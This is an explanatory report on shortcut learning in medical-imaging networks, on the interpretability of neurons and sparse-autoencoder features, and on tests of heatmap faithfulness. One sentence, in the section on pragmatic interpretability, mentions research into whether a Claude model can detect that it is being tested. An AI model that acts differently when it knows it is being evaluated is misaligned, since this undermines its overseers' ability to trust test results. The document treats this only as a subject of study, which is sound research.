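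The researchers also trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, varying only the random starting weights for the last stage of training. The copies' AUCs varied more on photos from a type of camera that was absent from training than on the standard test set. Two of the copies gave similar probabilities for the familiar cameras but clearly different ones for the new camera. A hospital with that camera could not have used the standard test results to choose the better copy. If a company retrains its network on the same data, the new version may fail on different patients even though its test score hasn't changed.

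### Signals that experts can't see

Some cues are hard to look for because people don't know the image contains them. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The networks achieved an AUC between 0.91 and 0.99 on X-rays, including X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied training data. Radiologists generally believe that nobody can tell a patient's race from such images.

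The researchers tested the obvious explanations. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and diagnoses alone reached at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and build reached 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of the image, which contain the information about bone density, made little difference. The networks usually did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with all of it. They also did well on images filtered to leave only fine detail, in which a person could no longer make out any anatomy. When the researchers covered the regions that heatmaps had marked as important, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or higher.

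Gichoya and colleagues could not identify the cue. They doubted that it came from how the images were taken, partly because the networks still worked on images from a single hospital or type of machine. But in 2024 William Lotter studied two of the same image collections and found that the settings used to take and process X-rays affected the predictions. Part of the signal may therefore come from the way hospitals image different patients, and nobody has fully explained the rest.

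A network that can be trained to recognise race doesn't necessarily use race to detect disease, but it can do so if the disease is more common in one group in the training data. The same is true of sex. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* describes this problem in photoacoustic imaging, which uses light and sound to show blood vessels. Men and women differ in the thickness of their skin and fat, which affects the images. A network meant to detect narrowed arteries can therefore detect the patient's sex instead.

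Networks can also detect sex from photographs of the retina, at the back of the eye. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on images from 284,335 patients and predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* cites evidence that ophthalmologists do no better than chance at this. Poplin and colleagues' heatmaps mostly marked the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. But they made the heatmaps with smaller, less accurate networks than those that achieved the 0.97, so the better networks may have used something else.

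In mid-2020, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues wrote in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the result. Since then, *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning* has reported an AUC of 0.94, with the best results from photos centred on the optic disc and weaker results for people over 65. According to *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, two other studies pointed to different locations, one to the optic disc and the other to the fovea, the spot responsible for sharp central vision. Even an agreed location would not tell an ophthalmologist what to look for there, because the cue could be a colour, a shape or the angle of a blood vessel.

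### What the remedies miss

Testing a network at other hospitals catches cues peculiar to one place, but not those found everywhere. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, so many X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung also show a drain. Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to detect the drain. It could then do well wherever the test images include treated patients, but miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. Some of the performance that remained after the move to Spain may therefore have come from shortcuts too. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the original performance reflected real signs of COVID-19.

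Training on images from more hospitals can even create a shortcut, as it did with images from Mount Sinai and NIH. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that adding data doesn't necessarily help.

A trainer can make a known cue useless by balancing the data. If 10% of the selected scans from each hospital show the disease, recognising the hospital no longer helps. A network trained on balanced pneumonia data did about equally well in Indiana and at the original hospitals. But a trainer can balance only what someone has recorded or noticed. Within Mount Sinai, 41.1% of the portable X-rays from the wards showed pneumonia, compared with 32.8% of those from the emergency department. A network could tell the two departments apart in all 6,254 test images. Zech and colleagues learned only afterwards, by looking through the images, that the departments used scanners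 from different manufacturers and that one stored its images with black and white reversed.

Balancing is also impossible if every positive image comes from one source and every negative image from another. Joseph Janizek, a researcher on the COVID-19 study, told the University of Washington that the usual methods of correcting for such cues fail in that case too.

Trainers can also try to remove a cue from the network. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) tried to remove the direction of the X-ray beam. A second network learned to predict the direction from the first network's output, and training penalised the first network whenever the prediction was right. The resulting pneumonia detector did better at outside hospitals than an ordinary one. After Kauffmann and colleagues removed the parts of CLIP that responded most strongly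 to text, adding a logo to the truck pictures hardly affected accuracy.

Both teams knew which cue to remove. Healthcare in Europe reports that correcting for known biases helped only marginally with the knee X-rays, because the networks learned other hidden patterns. Race is even harder to remove because its signal is spread across the whole image and all levels of detail. In 2024 Yuzhe Yang and colleagues trained networks to discard information about race, sex and age. This reduced the differences in error rates between groups at the original hospitals, but often not at new ones.

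Newer tools check for particular shortcuts before anyone uses the network. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each respond to one property, such as sharpness. If one of them can separate the positive images in a collection from the negative ones, that property is a possible shortcut. This happened with sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public COVID-19 collection compiled by computer scientists, but not in three collections compiled by medical professionals. *RoentMod* tests finished networks by adding signs of one disease to an X-ray and checking whether the scores for other diseases also rise. Each test covers only the properties or diseases its designers chose.

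Hiding part of the image requires less guesswork. If a network still detects a disease when the relevant organ is covered, it must be using something else. *Mask of Truth* found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays this way. The same test found nothing suspicious for glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve. But covering the rest of the image won't reveal a shortcut that lies inside the relevant region. A heatmap can also mark the right place even if the network uses the wrong property of it.

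## Why neurons and layers are hard to read

To find out which property of an image region a network uses, researchers have to work out what its activations stand for. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that attempts this. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's aim as understanding the computations behind a network's abilities. Researchers in the field initially hoped that each neuron would stand for one thing a person could name.

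### Curves, cars and cats

In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues set out this hope in *Zoom In*, an article about InceptionV1, a convolutional network that Google built in 2014 to sort photographs. One of its early layers contains about ten neurons that each respond to curved lines at a particular angle. To check this, the researchers used gradient descent to create a picture that maximised one such neuron's activation, and got a pattern of curves. The photographs that activated the neuron most also contained curves. When they rotated one of these photographs, the neuron's activation fell and that of the neuron for the next angle rose. They also found that the neuron's weights were positive for short line segments along the curve and negative for segments that cross it.

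A few layers later, the researchers found a neuron that detects cars. It has positive weights for windows in the upper part of the area it covers and wheels in the lower part, which is close to how a person might define a car. They called a group of features connected by weights in this way a circuit.

Other neurons were harder to explain. One in a later layer, 4e:55, responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic because it responds to several things that people see as unrelated. If its activation is high, an observer can't tell whether the network has detected a cat or a car.

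In the last layer of a face-recognition network, even a few neurons that each represent one feature are hard to find. In 2021 Connor Parde and colleagues studied the output units of a network trained to recognise faces. A random 3% of the units was enough to identify people well. Every unit carried some information about identity, but each was also affected by the person's sex and the angle of the head. No unit stood for a long nose, a square jaw or a particular person.

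Match scores between face embeddings usually depend only on the angle between them, so rotating all the embeddings together would change what each number measures without changing any score. The training objective therefore gives no reason to expect a facial feature to correspond to one particular number. In a layer with the usual activation function, which sets each neuron's negative total to zero, a rotation would change the results, so single neurons there are more likely to mean something. David Bau and colleagues found evidence of this in 2017, when they compared the image areas that activated each neuron with outlines people had drawn around objects, parts and textures. Many neurons matched a labelled concept, but far fewer random mixtures of neurons did.

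### Three features in two neurons

The leading explanation for neurons like 4e:55 has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, A and B, but the network needs three features: cat face, car front and bottle. It can represent each one as a direction, with 120 degrees between any two of them. (The two neurons here output their totals directly, so activations can be negative.)

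| Feature present | Activation of A | Activation of B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat face | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Car front | 0.5 | −0.87 |
| Bottle | −1 | 0 |

To read a feature back, the next layer multiplies the two activations by the numbers in that feature's row and adds up the products. For a picture with only a cat face, this gives

cat face: (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.87 × 0.87) = 1

car front: (0.5 × 0.5) + (−0.87 × 0.87) = −0.5

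bottle: (−1 × 0.5) + (0 × 0.87) = −0.5

ReLU, the usual activation function, turns both negative totals into 0, so the next layer receives only the 1 for the cat face. The same happens with a car front or a bottle on its own.

If a cat face and a car front appear together, the activations add up to 1 for A and 0 for B. The totals are 0.5 for the cat face, 0.5 for the car front and −1 for the bottle, so the cat face and car front each register at half strength. If all three features are present, the activations cancel out and the next layer receives no signal.

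Neuron A has the same activation for cat faces and car fronts, much like neuron 4e:55, so someone who studied it by itself could not tell which of the two was in the image. They would need to look at the activations of A and B together.

This arrangement works better when features rarely occur together. If each of the three is in 1% of pictures, independently of the others, only about 1% of the pictures that contain any of them contain more than one. If each is in half of all pictures, that share is 57%, and the errors would usually outweigh the benefit of the extra feature. Larger layers have room for far more features. In a layer of 1,024 neurons, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.03, compared with 0.5 in this example, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

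In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained tiny networks on artificial features and found that gradient descent, without being programmed to, produces superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. The networks represented only the most important features when features were often active. When features were rarely active, the networks used superposition, and the directions representing the features formed regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons. The Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains the pentagon, in which two neurons represent five concepts. These experiments show that superposition can happen, but not how much superposition occurs in a network trained on photographs.

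### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, researchers need a way to find them. The main tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first as a combination of a few features from a long list, known as a dictionary. It has two steps and a loss:

encoder: f = ReLU(W<sub>e</sub>a + b<sub>e</sub>)

decoder: â = W<sub>d</sub>f + b<sub>d</sub>

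loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ × (f<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub> + … )

Here a is the list of activations from one layer, f is the much longer list of feature strengths, and â is the reconstruction of a from f. W and b are weights and biases. Each column of W<sub>d</sub> is one feature's direction, and the program keeps its length at 1. The first part of the loss penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once, with λ setting how heavily. Some versions replace this second penalty with a fixed limit on how many features can be active.

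*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used this method to extract many interpretable features from a small language model. The method has also worked on image networks. In 2024 Liv Gorton applied it to the early layers of InceptionV1 and found additional curve detectors for angles that the known curve neurons had missed. In 2025 Thomas Fel and colleagues built a dictionary of 32,000 features for DINOv2. Some of the features that DINOv2's classifier relied on were active everywhere in the picture except on the object. These features are readable once someone has worked out the pattern, but few people would have thought to look for them.

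The features depend partly on the tool, though. Bricken and colleagues found that when they made the dictionary larger, one feature often split into several narrower ones, and there is no obvious size at which to stop. The penalty can also merge features. In the example with two neurons, a cat face and a car front together produce the activations 1 and 0. Two separate features, each with a strength of 1, add 2λ to the loss. A single feature for "cat face with car front", which points along A, adds only λ. If cats often sat in front of cars in the training pictures, the autoencoder could reduce its loss by learning the combined feature, even though the original network handles the two separately.

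According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams have produced conflicting maps of the same model. Features that looked precise have also turned out to be vague. One that seemed to stand for God could be active on any text with a religious or awed tone, and on some text with no clear connection.

The reconstruction also leaves out information that the network uses, so a researcher who reads only the features misses it. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that when a language model continues its computation from the reconstructed activations of a single layer, its predictions usually become as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth of the computing power, and sometimes less than a hundredth.

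Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, and found that common summary scores for the features were similar to those for trained models. These scores included how well an automatic description predicted when a feature was active. One possible reason is that the structure is already in the data and passes through random weights largely intact. Some features of trained networks clearly reflect what the network learned, but a good average score doesn't show this, so researchers need to compare their features with those of an untrained network.

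A further problem arises if the network doesn't represent a property as a straight direction. Goodfire, an AI interpretability startup, trained a small network to predict the next frame in a simulation of a car on a hilly track. According to Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, the embeddings for different positions of the car lay along a curve. When the researchers moved the activations along this curve, the car in the predicted frame moved smoothly up and down the hill, but when they moved them in a straight line between two positions, the frame became garbled or the car jumped elsewhere. Image networks also represent colours on curved surfaces. A sparse autoencoder tends to break a curve or surface into many small features whose connection is no longer visible. In a language model, Goodfire found a curve of words that rhyme more or less closely with "-ore". The automatic labels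 for the features along it included words beginning with "Hor", the word "correlation" and human evolutionary history, but none were about rhyme.

### Whether people can read the features

Researchers often judge whether a feature is readable after studying it for a long time. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested readability with people who had no such experience, and compared six networks.

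Earlier studies had shown participants some pictures that strongly activated a neuron and some that barely did, then asked which of two new pictures would activate it. Colin and colleagues found a flaw in this test. They replaced the strongly activating pictures with ones from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the neuron, so participants should have been right half the time. Instead, they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, because they could often rule out the wrong picture. In the original test, participants had been right 83% of the time for ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. Compared with the new baselines, that is a gain of 23 points for ResNet-50 and 27 for the transformer.

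Their new test had no wrong picture to rule out. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each network's last layer, using about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. For most of the networks the dictionary had 7,680 features, of which at most 38 could be active for any one patch of a picture. They then took 559 photographs and chose the three features that mattered most to the classification of each one. For each feature, a participant saw an artificial picture that activated it strongly, the nine photographs that did so most, and heatmaps of where in each photograph the feature was active. There were two tasks:

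- **Localizability:** the participant saw a new photograph and clicked where the feature would be active.
- **Semanticity:** the participant described the feature in a few words and rated their own confidence from 1 to 5.

A click's score depends on how active the feature is at that spot compared with the rest of the photograph. A spot with average activity scores 50 and the most active spot scores 100. If the average lies at the 70th percentile, because most of the picture is inactive, a click on a spot at the 91st percentile is 21/30 of the way from the average to the top and scores 50 + 50 × 0.7 = 85.

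The researchers scored the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is how well a description matches crops from the nine photographs, according to CLIP's embeddings, with a chance level of 0.19. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are. Of about 440 participants, 377 passed the checks on attention and practice trials, leaving about 13,400 answers to analyse.

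| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | labels | labels | images only | images only | captions | captions |
| Localizability | 80.3 | 86 | 71 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

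ViT-B, an ordinary transformer trained on category labels, scored higher on all three measures of readability than each of the four newer general-purpose networks of the same size. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, which came last on localizability and agreement, so a researcher's feeling of having understood a feature is poor evidence that they have.

Across the six networks, readability had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy at classifying photographs, outlining objects or telling which patches belong to the same object. With so few networks, though, only a very strong correlation could have been significant, and the estimates for the first two tasks were negative, ranging from −0.48 to −0.77. The study shows that better networks aren't automatically easier to read, but it can't rule out that they are harder to read. The comparison may also favour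 the networks trained on labels, because the researchers used ImageNet's pictures and categories to choose the features.

The best predictor was locality, meaning how concentrated a feature's activity is in one part of the picture. Its correlation with localizability was 0.91. A feature that is active only on a turtle's shell is easier to point to and name than one that is weakly active across the shell, the water and the bank. DINOv3, whose training rewards local features, scored almost 9 points higher than DINOv2. Networks whose broad similarity judgements were closer to people's also had more readable features, but agreement with people about fine visual similarity made no clear difference. A different training objective might therefore make networks more readable, though nobody has yet tested whether that would reduce accuracy.

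### The dispute over the cat and car neuron

Colin and colleagues used sparse autoencoders because they assumed that individual neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, challenged that assumption in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. In the essay, he withdraws an interpretation he had helped make famous.

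After looking again at the pictures for neuron 4e:55, Cammarata concluded that it detects a V shape, such as a cat's pointed face or the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that the neuron responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it doesn't respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These cases support the new description, because nobody would have predicted them from "cats and cars". In a revision of 30 October, Cammarata clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V is what they have in common. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes Cammarata's estimate that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons like this, each of which detects a pose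 shared by different objects.

*Zoom In* also cited, as evidence for superposition, a circuit in which the car feature seemed to spread across several dog neurons in the next layer. Cammarata now thinks this was a misreading too, because no later neuron recovers the car feature from that combination. He attributes most remaining puzzles to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones during training. For example, a neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

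Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its design, without making it larger or changing its training data. He had found almost no readable neurons in the original's last layer, but judges 99% to 100% of those in the retrained version's last layer easily readable. Earlier work gives some support to the claim that a network's design affects how readable it is. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers reported on their website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, that a different activation function increased the share of neurons that seemed to match concepts people understand.

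The figures that attracted the most attention come from language models. In a 2023 project at OpenAI, Cammarata and colleagues could interpret only about 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in a model called GPT-2 XL. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a newer model, his preliminary estimate is that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. (A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that can go above and below zero has two.)

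The 1.7% figure cannot be compared directly with the 70% or 90% figures, as thezvi also points out. The 2023 project had GPT-4 write an explanation of each neuron and then predict the neuron's activations from that explanation alone. A neuron counted only if the predictions were accurate enough. Having one main meaning is a looser standard, and the Qwen figure is for a different model and counts poles. Cammarata himself says the share depends on what one counts as a single thing and whether one includes weak activations. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* may respond weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

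Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, accepts that the work is interesting but thinks the criterion is too loose. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

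Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because naming a neuron's main function explains very little of what the network does with it. Nanda also worries that a neuron with an innocent meaning could do something quite different in combination with others. "V shape" is a better description of 4e:55 than "cat or car", but an observer learns less from it about the network's answer, because the V alone doesn't distinguish cats from cars. Other neurons must do that, and someone who wants to know why the network answered "cat" has to find out which ones and how they combine. Cammarata agrees that how much combinations matter is an open question.

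Later tests on language models suggest that the combinations are large. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) describes a companion paper by Cammarata's colleague Curt Tigges and others, who kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the active parts of each layer and set the rest to zero. The loss rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 models needed to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed for each piece of text rose about twentyfold. Even if every neuron in a larger model has one clear meaning, a person would have to keep track of far more of them at once.

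Colin and colleagues' data don't directly settle the dispute, because they tested features from autoencoders, not neurons. The same clicking task would work for neurons, and would let researchers measure whether strangers can predict a neuron's activity instead of arguing about what counts as one meaning. For now, Cammarata's evidence is strongest for convolutional networks like InceptionV1. It weakens the best-known example of superposition in image recognition, but doesn't show that superposition is absent elsewhere. In 2023, researchers found clear cases in language models of both neurons with one meaning and features spread across polysemantic neurons.

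### From features to a computation

A complete list of the active features in every layer would still not explain a network's answer, because it would not show how the features in one layer produce those in the next. It would be like having photographs of each stage of baking a cake without the recipe.

It can be hard to divide credit among the inputs of even a single neuron. Suppose a "dog" neuron has two inputs, snout and fur, each 1 if present and 0 if not. Both weights are 1 and the bias is −1. With both features present, the total is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. With only one, it is 0. Removing either feature drops the activation from 1 to 0, so each seems responsible for all of it, and the two contributions add up to 200%. There is no single correct way to divide the credit, even though the weights are simple and the features are clearly labelled. In a deep network, thousands of such interactions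 follow one another, and different ones matter for different pictures.

Researchers have tried to make the steps easier to trace by replacing parts of the network with transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict a layer's output from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute directly to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. Connected features take the place of neurons, and a program can calculate the strengths of their connections for a particular input and draw them as a diagram.

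TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* describes what Anthropic found with this approach in 2025. Researchers gave its model Claude a line of verse ending in "grab it", and Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for possible rhymes were already active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, Claude ended the line with a different rhyme. This test is important because a feature can be active without affecting the output.

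The method has large gaps, however. Anthropic's researchers said that their diagrams gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A diagram describes the replacement, which doesn't always behave like the original network. It also takes the attention shares as given, so in a vision transformer it would not explain why the network combined one patch with another. Researchers don't even agree on what a circuit is. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, argues that researchers lack a clear account of a network's basic units of computation, and that this is the main problem rather than a detail to settle later.

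Partial understanding of a network can be useful even when people can't follow its whole computation. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* describes a tool that maps the combinations of activations that occur across hundreds of thousands of examples. The researchers used it to map how one network distinguished frying pans from woks, and found that the network associated noodles with woks. They confirmed this shortcut by adding noodles to the corner of a picture of a frying pan, which fooled the network 45% of the time.

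Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has made such limited goals its priority. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he explained that the team would choose tasks on current models where it could test whether its methods help. One example that influenced him was Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, or whether a Claude model can detect that it is being tested.

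## Heatmaps and written explanations of single decisions

Tracing how a network computes one kind of answer can take researchers months, but a radiologist may want to know within a minute why it flagged a particular X-ray. The usual substitutes are a heatmap and, with a multimodal chatbot, a few sentences of explanation. Both are quick to make and often look convincing, but checking whether they are right is much harder.

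An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to the reader, and faithful if it describes what the network computed. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) warn that a heatmap may highlight a tumour even though altering that area barely changes the output. A faithful heatmap can also look wrong. For example, a network may use the metal token in the corner of an X-ray as a shortcut. A faithful heatmap would highlight the token, and a doctor might dismiss the heatmap as mistaken.

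### From an image to a heatmap

The simplest heatmap uses slopes, as training does, but for pixels instead of weights. The program takes an image, a trained network and a category, and uses backpropagation to work out how much the category's score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter:

map value of pixel i = | ∂S / ∂x<sub>i</sub> |

Here S is the category's score and x<sub>i</sub> is the pixel's brightness. The result is one number per pixel. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes that these gradient maps tend to be noisy. They can also miss important evidence, because a slope describes only the effect of tiny changes. Suppose brightening a spot raises the score until the spot's brightness reaches 0.5, after which the score stays level. If the spot's brightness is 0.9, its slope is zero and the map leaves it blank, although painting it black would lower the score. A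 variant called Integrated Gradients deals with this by adding up the slopes along a path from a blank image to the real one.

Grad-CAM, probably the best-known method, uses the last convolutional layer, whose filters respond to larger patterns such as parts of objects. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, define it in two steps:

α<sub>k</sub> = (1/Z) × Σ<sub>i,j</sub> ∂y / ∂A<sup>k</sup><sub>ij</sub>

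map = ReLU( Σ<sub>k</sub> α<sub>k</sub> A<sup>k</sup> )

- y is the category's score.
- A<sup>k</sup> is the grid of activations from filter k, and Z is the number of positions in the grid.
- α<sub>k</sub> is the average slope for filter k, which measures how strongly that filter counts towards the category.

Suppose a snout filter has an α of 0.5 for "dog" and a fence filter has an α of −0.2. At a position where the snout filter's activation is 2 and the fence filter's is 3, the map value is (0.5 × 2) − (0.2 × 3) = 0.4. Where only the fence filter is active, the total is negative and the ReLU sets it to 0.

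For the chest X-ray network at the start of this report, the map has 10 by 10 positions, so each covers a square 32 pixels wide. The program enlarges the grid and smooths it into coloured blobs. Because this network ends with an average and a weighted sum, the map's values before the ReLU show exactly how much each of the 100 positions contributes to the total for a finding, excluding the bias. But the activations at each position depend on a much larger area than its square, so the cue the network used may lie outside the bright part of the map.

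Both methods need access to the network's weights. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, need only its outputs. Their program hides random parts of the image, runs the network on each masked copy, and averages the scores of the copies in which a given pixel was visible:

importance of a pixel = 1/(p × N) × Σ<sub>i</sub> score<sub>i</sub> × mask<sub>i</sub>

N is the number of masks, p is the chance that a mask leaves the pixel visible, and mask<sub>i</sub> is 1 if mask i does so and 0 if not. Here is a picture cut into four squares, with two visible at a time:

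| Visible squares | Score for "dog" |
|---|---|
| Snout and body | 0.9 |
| Snout and grass | 0.8 |
| Snout and sky | 0.6 |
| Body and grass | 0.4 |
| Grass and sky | 0.3 |
| Body and sky | 0.2 |

The snout is visible in three copies, so its importance is the average of their scores, (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.77. The body and the grass both get 0.50, and the sky gets 0.37. The grass matters as much as the dog's body, which suggests that the network is using a shortcut. The sky's value is well above zero mainly because the snout is also visible in one of its three copies, so only the differences between squares are informative.

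Petsiuk and colleagues used this method on a photo of sheep in which ResNet-50 had also detected a cow. The map for "cow" marked the one black sheep. They suggested that the training photos contained few black sheep, and a trainer could check whether this is true.

A counterfactual image shows a change that would alter the classifier's answer. For example, a program might edit a healthy scan until the classifier labels it "diseased". *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) then subtracts one image from the other to show what changed, and tests this on tuberculosis and brain tumour images. *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces* (Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues, 2022) does something similar for a network that classifies attributes of faces.

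The smallest change to an image that flips a classifier's answer is often an adversarial pattern that people cannot see. Most methods therefore use an image generator to keep the edits realistic, but the generator has separately learned what a diseased lung looks like. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) says this can make it hard to tell whether an edit reflects the classifier or the generator. The paper proposes a method without a generator, and argues that the most useful image for checking a classifier is one close to the original that the classifier labels as diseased, even if a more realistic one exists.

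### How researchers test faithfulness

If a heatmap is faithful, removing the parts it marks should change the output quickly. In the deletion test of Petsiuk and colleagues, a program removes pixels from most to least important, as ranked by the map, and records the score after each step. In the example above, removing the snout first, then the body, the grass and the sky, might lower the score from 0.95 to 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. The area under the curve of these scores is 0.34. Removing them in the opposite order might lower the score from 0.95 to 0.93, 0.9, 0.7 and 0, with an area of 0.75. A lower area means a better map. The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the most important pixels first, so a higher area is better.

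The result depends on what replaces the missing pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues note that an oval region on a plain background may look like a balloon to a classifier. Poolpol and colleagues measured the size of such effects with a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They compared several kinds of heatmap with a map of random numbers, and removed patches in four ways. These are some of the deletion scores:

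| How the program removes a patch | Random map | HiResCAM | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paints it black | 0.355 | 0.358 | 0.347 |
| Paints it white | 0.409 | 0.383 | 0.332 |
| Uses the image's darkest value | 0.476 | 0.388 | 0.323 |
| Leaves it out of the attention calculation | 0.512 | 0.417 | 0.336 |

Grad-CAM barely beat the random map when patches were blacked out. The black was far darker than anything in the scans, so it probably disrupted the network so much that the order of removing patches made little difference. Leaving patches out of the attention calculation avoids this problem, and Grad-CAM was clearly better than random in that test. HiResCAM, a variant designed to be more faithful, did worse than Grad-CAM in every row of the results table. Yet both methods marked the lesion in the illustrated malignant case, so a radiologist could not have told from the pictures which map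 was better. The network was right on only 57% of test scans, and the ranking may differ for more accurate networks.

Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with a map made by covering one patch of the image at a time and measuring the change in the network's score. The rank correlation between the two maps was 0.254, where 1 would mean that both ranked every part of the image in the same order of importance. This was higher than for the older methods they tested, but the two maps still disagreed considerably.

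Neater heatmaps are not necessarily more accurate. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compares Grad-CAM with a variant whose maps fit tightly around the fingers. The paper concludes that the broader Grad-CAM maps described its network more accurately, because the network combined evidence from the whole hand.

Removing pixels always produces strange images, so researchers have also tried deleting the supposedly important pixels from all the training images and training a new classifier on what remains, as *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) explains. If the heatmaps were right, accuracy should fall sharply. According to Poolpol and colleagues, several methods did little better than random maps on this test. But the new classifier can learn cues that the original never used, so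 a small drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the heatmaps were wrong about the original.

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of tests for explanation methods, describes a check in which researchers apply a method to a model simple enough for people to read, then compare the explanation with how the model works. A method that fails this check is hard to trust, and one that passes may still fail on a deep network.

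### Heatmaps that survive random weights

A much simpler test reduced confidence in several popular methods. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working back to the first. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the learned computation should change completely.

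Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the trained weights were replaced with random ones. Guided Backpropagation, which sharpens gradient maps by discarding negative slopes as it works back through the layers, produced nearly the same picture with either set of weights. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps. The maps from both guided methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training.

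With Integrated Gradients, randomising the weights scrambled which pixels counted for or against the category, but people could still make out the bird in the map. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, traced this to a step that multiplies the slopes by the image, which copies the bird's outline into the map whatever the weights are.

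Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise the labels. For one of these networks, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant, which people could easily mistake for a sensible explanation.

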